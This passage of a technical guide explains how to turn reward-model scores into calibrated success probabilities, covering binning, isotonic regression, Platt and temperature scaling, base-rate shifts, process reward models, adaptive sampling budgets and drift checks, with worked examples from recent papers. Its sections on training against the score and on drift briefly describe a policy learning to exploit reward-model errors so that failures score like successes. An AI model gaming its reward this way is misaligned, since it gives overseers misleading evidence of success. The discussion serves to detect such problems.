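Binning doesn't reliably preserve the order of the raw scores. All candidates in a bin get the same probability, and by chance a higher bin can have a lower success rate than the one below it. A best-of-N system that used the mapped probabilities would then pick the lower-scored candidate.

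### Isotonic regression

Like binning, isotonic regression assumes no particular shape for f, but it requires that f never decrease. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) applied it to classifier scores in *Transforming Classifier Scores into Accurate Multiclass Probability Estimates*. The algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, is from the 1950s. It starts with each label as its own block, in order of increasing score. Whenever a block's average is lower than the previous block's, the algorithm merges the two and averages their labels.

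For example, five candidates might have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ordered from lowest score to highest. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the algorithm pools the two and replaces each with their average, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decreases, so the algorithm stops. No non-decreasing sequence has a smaller squared error on these outcomes.

Sometimes one merge requires another. With outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0, averaging the last two gives 0.5, which is lower than the second candidate's 1, so the second candidate must be merged with them. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67.

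The example also shows why isotonic regression needs a lot of data. It gave the lowest-scored candidate a probability of 0 based on one failure, and the top two a probability of 1 based on two successes. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling across many kinds of classifier. Platt scaling did better on small calibration sets, and isotonic regression did as well or better from about 1,000 cases upward.

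Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two candidates, but it creates ties, like the pair at 0.5. A system that needs to choose a candidate and report its probability of success can choose by raw score and use the map only for the probability.

| Method | What it fits | Rough number of labels | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number, T | Hundreds | Preserved |
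| Platt scaling | Two numbers, a and b | Hundreds | Preserved if a is positive |
| Histogram binning | One success rate per bin | About 100 per bin | Ties within bins; neighbouring bins can swap |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function | About 1,000 | Never reversed, but ties appear |

A negative slope in Platt scaling would reverse the order of the scores. It would also mean that higher scores went with fewer successes on the dev set, which is a reason to reject the reward model or look for a bug.

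### Preferred or correct?

All four methods also work on the difference between two scores, with a label for which answer was better. The result is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, which can't be converted into a probability of success.

Suppose the Platt map with a = 2 and b = −1 is correct for single candidates. One pair has scores of 1.2 and 0.2, which means success probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35. Another pair has scores of −0.8 and −1.8, which means 0.07 and 0.01. Call the higher-scored candidate A and the other B. If the outcomes are independent given the scores and exactly one of the two candidates is correct, then

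P(A is the correct one) = sigmoid((2r_A − 1) − (2r_B − 1)) = sigmoid(2(r_A − r_B))

Both pairs have a difference of 1 and the shift b cancels, so the pairwise probability is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 for each. A developer can derive this probability from a map for single scores, but a map fitted to differences does not include b, so it gives 0.88 both to a pair with a probably correct candidate and to a pair in which both candidates are almost certainly wrong.

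In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) convert the margin, which is the gap between two answers' scores, into a probability using sigmoid(a × margin + b). They trained their reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations and tested it on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. They fitted a and b on half the data and measured calibration on the other half. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs.

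A low ECE after Platt scaling is weak evidence by itself that margins are informative, since a fit to uninformative margins could also achieve it by giving every pair the model's average accuracy. Peng and colleagues provide better evidence that larger margins mean more reliable choices. On the roughly half of pairs with a margin above 0.2, the model was right 87% of the time, compared with 77.0% and 78.4% on all pairs for its two sizes.

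The WildReward paper also tested scores for single responses, using 948 responses that had drawn clearly positive or negative feedback. WildReward had a higher AUC than reward models trained on pairs, which the paper interprets as a sign of better calibration across prompts. But AUC measures only how well the scores separate the positive responses from the negative ones, and when the responses come from different conversations, differences in request difficulty can raise it as much as differences in response quality.

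### What a temperature did for two models

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a clean test of temperature scaling in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. Their reward model, ForeCritic, takes two machine-learning programs and gives the probability that each would score higher if both were run. An AI agent can use it to avoid running every program it writes, which can take hours. They trained ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs, used 250 more to choose among saved versions and another 250 to fit the temperature, and kept 12,438 for the final test.

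ForeCritic started from Kev-9B, a general-purpose decision model that had not learned from these program runs. The same treatment on both models gave very different results:

| | Kev-9B | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after scaling | 54.53% | 79.44% |
| Fitted temperature | 12.29 | 1.086 |
| ECE before → after | 0.345 → 0.025 | 0.025 → 0.016 |
| Log loss before → after | 1.525 → 0.685 | 0.436 → 0.433 |

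Temperature scaling changed neither model's decisions, because dividing both options' scores by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. Kev-9B's average confidence was 0.89 before scaling. A temperature of 12.29 turns 0.89 into 0.54, which is about how often the model was right. Its log loss after scaling was 0.685, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip, and none of its decisions passed a threshold of 0.6. By contrast, 38% of ForeCritic's decisions had a probability above 0.9, and 95.2% of those were correct. Kev-9B's ECE after scaling was the same as ForeCritic's before scaling, so a developer who looked only at ECE could see little reason to prefer either model.

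ForeCritic was well calibrated on the final test, but all 26 tasks appear in both the training and test data, and a program can occur in several pairs. On 91 pairs of newly written programs, each judged in both orders, it was right in 70.3% of the 182 judgments, and its ECE was about 0.037 with the old temperature. With so few judgments, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.05, so this sample can rule out a large calibration error but not a moderate one.

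The missing b does less harm here than for single scores. If the order of presentation carries no information, two equally good programs should each get 0.5, and temperature scaling guarantees this whenever the model scores them equally. It can't remove a bias toward whichever program comes first. When Lee, Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the programs in each of the 91 pairs, ForeCritic chose the same program in 69. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would cancel much of a consistent position bias, but it didn't improve accuracy in this sample.

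Even a perfectly calibrated win probability may be the wrong quantity to use when choosing between programs. The paper compares one program that always scores 0.6 with another that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of the time, so a preference model should choose it, but its expected score is only 0.31.

### Training on outcomes directly

ForeCritic was trained with log loss, a proper scoring rule, to predict which program actually won. Its ECE was 0.025 before any scaling, which suggests that training this way can avoid most of the later recalibration.

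The same loss also limits how many choices can go wrong. Let ε be the model's excess log loss, meaning the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. Lee, Yang and colleagues prove that

accuracy of the best possible choice − accuracy of the model's choice ≤ √(2ε)

An excess log loss of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound is loose because part of the excess can come from miscalibration that affects no decision. For example, temperature scaling cut ForeCritic's log loss by 0.0032. By the formula, an excess of that size could lower accuracy by up to 8 points, but here it had no effect on accuracy.

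Outcome labels can have more than two levels. WildReward uses four, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). Another language model assigned the levels by reading the user's next message. The reward model predicts the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, each trained with a log loss. The score is the expected level, which is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability that the level is above 2 is the most useful, since levels 3 and 4 are the positive ones.

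The meaning of that 0.6 depends on which data Peng and colleagues kept. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They recovered some implicit positives from the unclear group and dropped the rest of that group. So the model estimates the chance that a recognizable reaction is positive, given the mix of positive and negative reactions in the filtered dataset. A developer who wants the chance of success in another population still needs labels from that population and a mapping from scores to probabilities fitted to those labels.

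Further training can also recalibrate a finished process reward model, as Park and colleagues did with quantile regression.

### A map for each type of subtask

A single map from scores to probabilities is accurate only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of success on every kind of work. If a judge is strict about one kind and lenient about another, a developer can fit a separate map for each.

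In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) turn raw scores into probabilities of success while training language models to use tools. They split each attempt into subgoals, such as drawing a conclusion from a set of inequalities, and a language-model judge scores each subgoal from 0 to 3 using a rubric for the skill involved. For each type of subgoal, they then compute how often the whole task succeeded after each score. A lookup table raises a 2 if attempts with a 2 succeed about as often as attempts with a 3, and lowers scores that overstate the chance of success. The table preserves the order of scores within each type.

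The order of whole attempts can still change. Suppose one attempt scores 2 on a search and 3 on a calculation, while another scores 3 on the search and 2 on the calculation. Both average 2.5. If the table for searches raises a 2 to a 3, the first attempt's average becomes 3.0 and the second's stays at 2.5. The adjustment is meant to reorder attempts in this way, but errors in the table also affect the training reward.

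Such errors are likely for rare types. By the end of training, SCRIBE had 424 clusters of skills for maths alone. With four possible scores, a table for each cluster would need 1,696 success rates, many of them estimated from few examples. A developer short of labels could fit one Platt slope for all types and let only the intercept b vary between types.

Another limitation is that the labels record only whether the whole task succeeded. A perfectly executed subgoal therefore counts as a failure if something goes wrong later, and subgoal types that mostly occur in hard tasks look worse than they are. Jiang and Ferraro report no calibration error before or after the adjustment. They checked 100 scores by hand and found no systematic disagreement. They also had the judge rescore 20 fixed subgoals for each kind of task, only two of which ever changed score. These checks suggest that the judge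 is consistent, but they don't test whether the lookup table made the scores more accurate.

### "Calibrated" as a rank

Some papers use "calibrated" for something that has nothing to do with success rates. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define an answer's calibrated reward as its rank among the answers that a fixed reference policy gives to the same prompt:

C(answer) = P(it outscores a random reference answer) + ½ · P(the two tie)

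Suppose five reference answers have scores of −1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.0. A new answer with a score of 1.1 beats three and ties with one, so its calibrated reward is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. Adding 40 to every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the 0.7 unchanged. The arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry model has for each prompt therefore does not affect the calibrated reward.

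The computation uses no outcome labels, so it doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be correct. The reference policy's own answers average 0.5 on every prompt by construction. Its highest-scored answer ranks near 1 even on a problem that it always gets wrong, and its lowest-scored answer ranks near 0 even on one that it always gets right.

The rank is useful because it determines exactly how best-of-N changes an answer's probability. If there are no ties, sampling N answers and keeping the best multiplies the probability of an answer with rank C by N · C^(N−1). The kept answer's average rank is N / (N + 1), or 0.8 for N = 4, whatever the reward model or the policy. Balashankar and colleagues use this to train a policy that will later run with best-of-N, rewarding it with an increasing function of the rank. They estimate each rank from 100 reference answers, which with 95% confidence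 keeps the error below 0.14 for all answers to a prompt. In best-of-4 comparisons against the original policy, judged by a larger model, their method's win rate was higher than that of the best competing method by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and 8% for summaries.

In their section on miscalibration, they took ten random prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogues, sampled 100 answers to each from the reference policy, and plotted each answer's reward score against its rank. If the scores were already ranks, the points would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts the points lie far from it, and the distance varies between prompts, so a fixed threshold on the raw score can let through very different shares of answers on different prompts.

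The plot can't show whether the reward model overestimates or underestimates the chance of success, and even a model that predicted those chances perfectly could deviate from the diagonal. If all 100 answers to an easy prompt had a true success probability between 0.90 and 0.95, that model's scores would all fall in that range, while their ranks would run from 0 to 1.

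## Why can the same score mean a different chance of success for another model or task?

A calibration map records how often candidates with a given score succeeded on the dev set. That frequency depends on the policy and the tasks as well as on the reward model. Suppose 50% of a policy's candidates succeed on the dev set, and 70% of those with a certain raw score succeed. A developer then applies the map to harder tasks, where only 10% of the policy's candidates succeed. Even if the reward model separates successes from failures as well as before, a candidate with the same raw score now has about a 21% chance of success.

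### Correcting for a new base rate

The 21% comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

odds of success at this score = base-rate odds × (share of successes with this score / share of failures with this score)

At a base rate of 50%, the base-rate odds are 1. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, so this score is 2.33 times as common among successes as among failures. At a base rate of 10%, the base-rate odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of 0.26 / 1.26 = 0.21.

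For any pair of base rates,

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If the base rate rose to 90% instead, the odds would be 2.33 × 9 = 21 and the probability 0.95. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, so it changes only b in a Platt map. The map sigmoid(2r − 1), fitted at a 50% base rate, becomes sigmoid(2r − 3.2) at 10%, and the probability for a raw score of 1.2 drops from 0.80 to 0.31. Temperature scaling has no b, so it can't make this change. The candidates stay in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same winner, but a rule such as "submit above 0.5" accepts far fewer candidates at the 10% base rate.

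The correction requires the new base rate, which is simplest to estimate by labeling a random sample of new candidates. At a base rate of 10%, 200 independent labels give a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The scores alone can also reveal the base rate. Suppose a calibrated reward model scored half the dev candidates 0.8 and the other half 0.2, at a base rate of 50%. Then 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures scored 0.8. If only 26% of a new policy's candidates score 0.8, its base rate π must satisfy

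0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26

which gives π = 0.10. With many score values, a developer can use the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method, which Roitman lists in his glossary. It corrects every score using a guess for π, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Starting from 0.50, the guesses in this example go to 0.36, then 0.27, and settle at 0.10.

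### When the correction fails

All of this assumes that the distribution of scores among successes stays the same across models and tasks, as does the distribution among failures, and that only the proportion of successes can change.

This assumption fails for a reward model whose scores already reflect task difficulty. In the earlier example, Scorer X scored every candidate 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one. On a set of only such hard tasks, it would score every candidate 0.2 and 20% would succeed, so its scores would still be calibrated. Adjusting them for a fall in the base rate from 50% to 20% would change 0.2 to 0.06, which is too low.

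Training a policy against the score breaks the assumption in a more harmful way. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring candidates more likely, including those that fail. In the two-score example, if training leaves the base rate at 50% but 80% of failures now score 0.8, just like the successes, then both scores mean a 50% chance. The base-rate correction changes nothing, because the base rate hasn't moved. The label-free estimate does worse. Since 80% of candidates score 0.8, it gives π = 1, which would mean that every candidate succeeds. No calibration map can fix this, because the scores no longer separate successes from failures.

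### Why an unfinished solution has no single success probability

An unfinished solution's chance of success depends on the policy that continues it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) makes the same point about whether a model has enough evidence to answer a question. The paper estimates success from repeated answers by one fixed policy, and the confidence trained on those estimates is calibrated only to that policy.

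Qiao and colleagues split a process reward model's error accordingly. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability when the policy that generated the training continuations finishes the solution, and q₂ the success probability when the current policy finishes it. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Better training can reduce the first part of the error, r − q₁, but not the second, q₁ − q₂. If r = 0.75, q₁ = 0.70 and q₂ = 0.30, the error is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, and the change of policy causes nearly all of it.

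To look at the first part alone, they compared scores with the same kind of labels as in the training dataset. The errors were centred on zero for one held-out group of problems similar to the training data, and much larger for a geometry collection left out of training. They then had a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish the solutions. The scores were too high on average for both familiar geometry problems and MathVision, a visual maths benchmark. The bias was larger on MathVision, but those problems were also new to the reward model, so only the result on familiar problems points mainly to the change of policy.

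Changing how a model samples its output also changes the policy. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) predicts whether a partly generated answer will end up correct, using models that write text in blocks. It fits separate Platt maps for random sampling and for greedy decoding, which avoids random choices. On 20,744 partial answers to 1,319 school maths problems, the map for random sampling cut the ECE from 0.095 to 0.021. Each map covers all blocks, so the scores may still be too high early in an answer and too low later, or the reverse. The result also doesn't show that the scores are calibrated on other benchmarks, or after the system starts regenerating blocks in response to them.

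### Recalibrating with the policy's own continuations

Park and colleagues recalibrate a process reward model separately for each policy. The policy attempts 500 questions from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition maths problems, eight times each. It then generates eight continuations from every step of every attempt, and the share that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. If each attempt has 20 steps, this requires 500 × 8 × 20 × 8 = 640,000 continuations, and each new policy needs its own set. Each label is also noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.18.

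They replace the reward model's output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the success probability: 10%, 50% and 90%. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate. Among partial solutions that look alike to the model, only one in ten should have a lower success probability. For quantile β, the loss on one label is

β × (label − prediction) if the prediction is too low

(1 − β) × (prediction − label) if it is too high

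With β = 0.1, a prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 when the label is 0.4, but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 when the label is 0.8. The best prediction is therefore low enough that only about a tenth of the labels fall below it.

All three outputs start at the original score. Park and colleagues then train the new layer together with low-rank adapters, a small set of weights added inside the network. The adapted model still takes the question and the steps as input, so it can assign different probabilities to two partial solutions that had the same original score. A map fitted to the score alone can't do this, and the temperature, isotonic and histogram maps they tried did poorly on harder problems.

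They report calibration for the 50% quantile, the median, although calibration concerns the mean. Suppose that 60% of a set of indistinguishable partial solutions never succeed and the other 40% succeed 90% of the time. The median success probability is 0, but 36% of continuations succeed. Even a perfect quantile model would be miscalibrated if a developer read its median as the chance of success.

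The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a public process reward model, with six policies. MATH500 contains 500 problems of the same kind as the calibration questions. AIME24-25 contains 60 harder problems from a US mathematics competition, none of them used for calibration.

| Policy | Brier score, MATH500 | Average calibration error, MATH500 | Brier score, AIME | Average calibration error, AIME |
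|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.279 → 0.184 | 0.194 → 0.003 | 0.492 → 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.237 → 0.188 | 0.227 → 0.041 | 0.458 → 0.399 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.155 → 0.146 | 0.330 → 0.073 | 0.394 → 0.289 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.098 → 0.123 | 0.289 → 0.072 | 0.389 → 0.283 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.131 → 0.109 | 0.385 → 0.078 | 0.361 → 0.157 |
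| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.110 → 0.113 | 0.414 → 0.069 | 0.368 → 0.126 |

Recalibration improved the Brier score and the ECE in all twelve cases. Average calibration error rose on MATH500 for Qwen-2.5-7B and very slightly for R1-Qwen-7B, but these rises may not be real, because the MATH500 values that Park and colleagues report for average calibration error before recalibration equal the ECE to four decimal places for all six policies. That would be a strange coincidence for two different averages.

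The AIME Brier scores look better than they are because these policies rarely succeed there. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of problems. If its partial solutions succeed about as rarely as its full attempts, always predicting zero would give a Brier score of 0.004 or less, so the recalibrated model's 0.003 is little evidence of skill. R1-Qwen-7B solves 14%, so the drop in its Brier score from 0.414 to 0.069 is more informative, although much of that improvement could also come from lowering every reward-model score.

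### How many attempts are enough?

Park and colleagues put the recalibrated scores into the sampling formula given earlier, to decide how many attempts a policy should make at each question. The formula has a short derivation. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To get at least one success with probability C, a developer needs

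(1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

With C = 0.99 and p = 0.2, the formula gives 4.61 / 0.223 = 20.6, so the policy needs 21 attempts. If an overconfident reward model estimates p as 0.9 when it is really 0.2, the formula gives only 2 attempts, which have a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of including a success. If the model instead estimates 0.2 when p is really 0.9, the policy makes 19 more attempts than it needs but will almost certainly still succeed.

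Calibrated averages can also lead to too few attempts. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking questions have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. The calibrated probability for the group is 0.5, which gives 7 attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then almost 100% on the easy questions but only 52% on the hard ones, which averages to 76% instead of 99%. This is the reason for using the 10% quantile, which is 0.1 here and gives 44 attempts.

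Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for budgets set this way. With C = 0.99 and the 10% quantile, the guarantee is at best 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89. It holds only if the reward model always picks a correct candidate when there is one, N has no upper limit, and new questions resemble the calibration questions, which the AIME questions don't.

### What the adaptive budget saved

In the experiment, the recalibrated model used only the question to set a budget of up to 64 attempts, with C = 0.99 and the 10% quantile. The original reward model then picked the answer. The table compares this method with always sampling 64 attempts.

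| Policy | MATH500 accuracy, fixed → adaptive | Share of 64 attempts used | AIME accuracy, fixed → adaptive | Share of 64 attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% → 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% → 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% → 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% → 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% → 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% → 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% → 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% → 18.9% | 91% |
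| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% → 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% → 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% → 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% → 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive budget used 36% to 77% fewer attempts and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The original scores were useless for setting the budget because they were so high that each question got about one attempt. The reward model was also given only the question, so the budget was the same for the weakest policy as for the strongest.

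On AIME, the adaptive budget saved at most 9% of attempts, and three policies lost accuracy. R1-Qwen-7B lost almost nine points while using 96% of the attempts. A cut that small shouldn't lower accuracy that much by itself. The fixed-budget results are whole numbers of problems out of 60 (16 for R1-Qwen-7B), which suggests a single selection per problem, while the adaptive results average 100 trials. Luck in the single selection could explain much of the losses and of Qwen-2.5-7B's seven-point gain.

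The rule also uses the most attempts on the problems a model is least likely to solve. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 attempts on every AIME problem and solved 1.7% of the problems. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead abstain or pass such a problem to a stronger model.

Recalibration had a less clear benefit with Math-Shepherd, another process reward model. On MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4% accuracy using 8.5% of the attempts with the original scores, and 83.5% using 10.5% with the recalibrated scores. The scores of a third reward model, ReasonEval, were fairly well calibrated from the start but were a poor guide to which answer to pick. Best-of-64 with ReasonEval lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%.

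Park and colleagues also used the estimates in beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions. This substantially reduced the number of generations in most cases, on both AIME and MATH500. However, they had the resources for only one run per setting, and a single run on 60 problems is weak evidence about accuracy.

### Three successors from 2026

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* addresses the noise in the labels. Its model, BetaPRM, learns from the count of successful continuations (12 of 16, say) and predicts a distribution over the success probability. The distribution has a mean μ and a concentration κ, and its standard deviation is

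√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For μ = 0.75, the standard deviation of the Beta distribution is 0.22 when κ = 3 and 0.06 when κ = 47, so two steps with the same score can deserve different levels of trust. In best-of-16 selection on four visual reasoning benchmarks, BetaPRM beat a standard process reward model by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the underlying network. An adaptive version, which stops sampling when the leading candidate's cautious score exceeds every other candidate's optimistic score, used up to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16, with higher accuracy.

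This stopping rule compares candidates with one another, so it can work even if all the scores are too high. BetaPRM doesn't correct for a change of policy. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, its probabilities were no better calibrated than the standard model's, with an average ECE of 0.286 over four benchmarks, against 0.257 for the standard model.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, address two weaknesses of quantile regression. The developer must choose the quantiles before training, and a separately trained 60% quantile can fall below the 50% one. Their method learns all the quantiles at once using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, matching them in order achieves this. If the starting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the target values are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.2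 goes to 0, 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.6. Such a map never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross. The map also depends on the reward model's internal representation of the partial solution, so it can vary with the content.

When all the quantiles are available, Ma and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts at each quantile, average these chances, and choose the smallest N for which the average reaches C. In the example with half the questions at 0.9 and half at 0.1, this gives 38 attempts, compared with 7 using the mean and 44 using the 10% quantile.

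With the same reward model that Park and colleagues mainly used, Ma and colleagues' method lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, against 25% and 47% for quantile regression. But the comparison favours the new method in several ways. The quantile baseline only added one layer to a frozen reward model and left out the changes Park and colleagues made inside the network. Ma and colleagues scored their own method by its mean prediction and the baseline by its median, although predicting the mean gives the best expected Brier score. Their MATH500 figures also include questions used for training.

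The AIME questions were new to both methods, and the results on them depended on the reward model. With Math-Shepherd, optimal transport made the average Brier score 52% worse than no calibration, and the quantile baseline made it 62% worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, the Brier score rose from 0.172 to 0.466 under optimal transport. Ma and colleagues list sensitivity to such changes in the problems as a limitation. A developer who fits either method on moderately difficult problems should test it on harder ones before relying on it.

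Qiao and colleagues try to handle errors in the reward model and changes of policy with one method. Their BayesianPRM has 20 output heads, each giving a success probability, and a small network that weights the heads by how reliable they are likely to be for the given partial solution. To counter overestimates, BayesianPRM then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−score/0.05) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, two equally weighted heads at 0.6 and 0.7 would average 0.65, but after this step the higher head has only 12% of the weight and the final score is 0.61. If the heads gave 0.3 and 0.9, the final score would be 0.30, so when the heads disagree strongly, the final score is close to the lowest head's score.

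Compared with a standard model, BayesianPRM lowered the average Brier score on four visual reasoning benchmarks from 0.209 to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. A separate experiment compared it with quantile regression, using a fifth of the training dataset to calibrate each. BayesianPRM had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.167 for quantile regression, but its best-of-16 accuracy was only 0.7 points higher, and results on single benchmarks varied by about that much between training runs. Qiao and colleagues left out optimal transport because its code was not public.

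BayesianPRM's Brier score was 0.173 in the first of these two experiments and 0.123 in the second, where the policy under test had generated the continuations for the calibration fifth. Best-of-16 accuracy barely changed, from 56.5% to 56.8%. Qiao and colleagues didn't set this up as a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that labels from the policy under test mainly improve the probabilities and do little for the choice among candidates.

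The correction in BayesianPRM only lowers scores. If the new policy is stronger than the one used to make the training labels, the scores will tend to be too low already, and the correction will push them further off. The strength of the correction is also fixed, and results on one of the four benchmarks were better with a weaker one.

### Detecting drift and refitting the map

A change in the distribution of scores is a warning sign that requires no labels to detect, but it doesn't show the cause. More high scores could mean that the policy has improved or that it has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

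The chance of success at a given score can also change when the distribution of scores stays the same. In the two-score example, half the dev candidates scored 0.8. Suppose the base rate falls from 50% to 25% and the share of failures that score 0.8 rises from 20% to 40%, while 80% of successes still score 0.8. The share of all candidates that score 0.8 is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50, as before. But a score of 0.8 now means a 40% chance of success, and 0.2 means 10%.

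Only fresh labels can rule this out. A developer can label one random candidate from each of n new tasks and compare the number of successes with the sum of the mapped probabilities f:

z = (number of successes − Σ f) / √(Σ f(1 − f))

If 100 candidates each have a mapped probability of 0.6, the expected number of successes is 60, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A count of 48 gives z = −2.4, and a deviation at least that large in either direction would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. A team that runs this check every week and reacts whenever z is beyond ±2 should expect two or three false alarms a year. A limit of ±3 would reduce that to about one every seven years, but the team would miss smaller changes.

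This check can miss errors that cancel out, such as high scores that are too high and low scores that are too low. To find those, the developer can fit a second Platt map on top of the old one:

new probability = sigmoid(a·z₀ + b)

Here z₀ is the log-odds of the old mapped probability. If nothing has changed, a is about 1 and b about 0. The fitted values also point to the type of change:

| Change in the two-score example | a | b |
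|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls from 50% to 10%, nothing else changes | 1 | −2.20 |
| Base rate falls to 25% and failures score higher | 0.65 | −1.30 |
| Training makes failures score as high as successes | 0 | 0 |

If a stays near 1, the developer can keep it there and fit only b. With 100 independent labels and a success rate near one half, b has a standard error of about 0.2, or 5 percentage points of probability. If a is well below 1, the scores separate successes from failures less well than before. Refitting can recalibrate the probabilities but can't restore that separation, so the developer should also measure within-task AUC and consider retraining or replacing the reward model.

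The labelled candidates should come from the same population the system applies the probabilities to. Labelling only submitted patches gives little evidence about whether low scores are accurate, because the system held back the patches that received them. Checking a process reward model requires new continuations from the current policy, because old ones measure the old policy's chance of success.

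Calibration is worth checking again, even without a warning sign, after any change to the policy's or reward model's weights, the sampling settings, the prompts, the mix of tasks or the test suite. Revising the test suite changes what counts as success. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change at every update, so a map from scores to chances of success that was fitted before training can go out of date during a single run.

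## How is a dev set built and used to choose a reward model?

Suppose a developer has several reward models and 400 tasks that none of them trained on. The policy produces eight candidates for each task, the developer labels all 3,200, and every reward model scores them. The developer splits the tasks into a dev set of 300 and a test set of 100. In the dev set, 100 tasks are used to fit a calibration map for each reward model, and the other 200 are used to compare the models and choose one. The test set is used to measure how well the chosen model works. If the reward model will only pick the best of N candidates, it needs no calibration map, so the developer can use all 300 dev tasks to choose it.

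### Tasks and candidates

The dev tasks should be as close as possible to a random sample of those the system will face. The wrong candidates should be typical too, because a reward model can be good at catching one kind of mistake and poor at catching another. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compares eight configurations, each a model with one way of questioning it, on 400 videos. The goal was to be accurate on "content-matched" wrong answers. Choosing the configuration that did best on a different kind, wrong answers that deny an event, lowered that accuracy in all 21 ways of splitting the videos. The splits reuse the same videos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments. On a separate split, with 200 videos for choosing and 200 for testing, the drop was 4.75 points, but the interval around it was about 13 points wide and included zero.

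The candidates should come from the policy that the reward model will score, with the same prompts and sampling settings, because a given score can mean a different chance of success for another policy. Each task needs several candidates, since best-of-N compares candidates for the same task. Only *mixed* tasks, where some candidates succeed and others fail, can show which reward model picks better. If each of n candidates succeeds independently with probability p,

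P(task is mixed) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.9, only 34% of tasks are mixed with four candidates each, but 81% are with sixteen.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) computes best-of-32 accuracy only on mixed tasks, with 3,483 from the number puzzle Countdown and 472 from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. This makes differences between selection methods easier to see, but the resulting accuracy isn't the success rate users would get. Suppose all candidates succeed on 40% of tasks, all fail on 20%, and the remaining 40% are mixed. Two reward models that pick correctly on 70% and 80% of the mixed tasks would succeed on 68% and 72% of all tasks.

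### Why the split must be by task

Splitting candidates at random, instead of whole tasks, lets a reward model recognize answers from its training and lets a calibration map learn the success rates of particular tasks. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, and a reward model gives all candidates for a task the same score, which differs between tasks but is unrelated to their difficulty. A flexible map can then use a task's score to learn its success rate.

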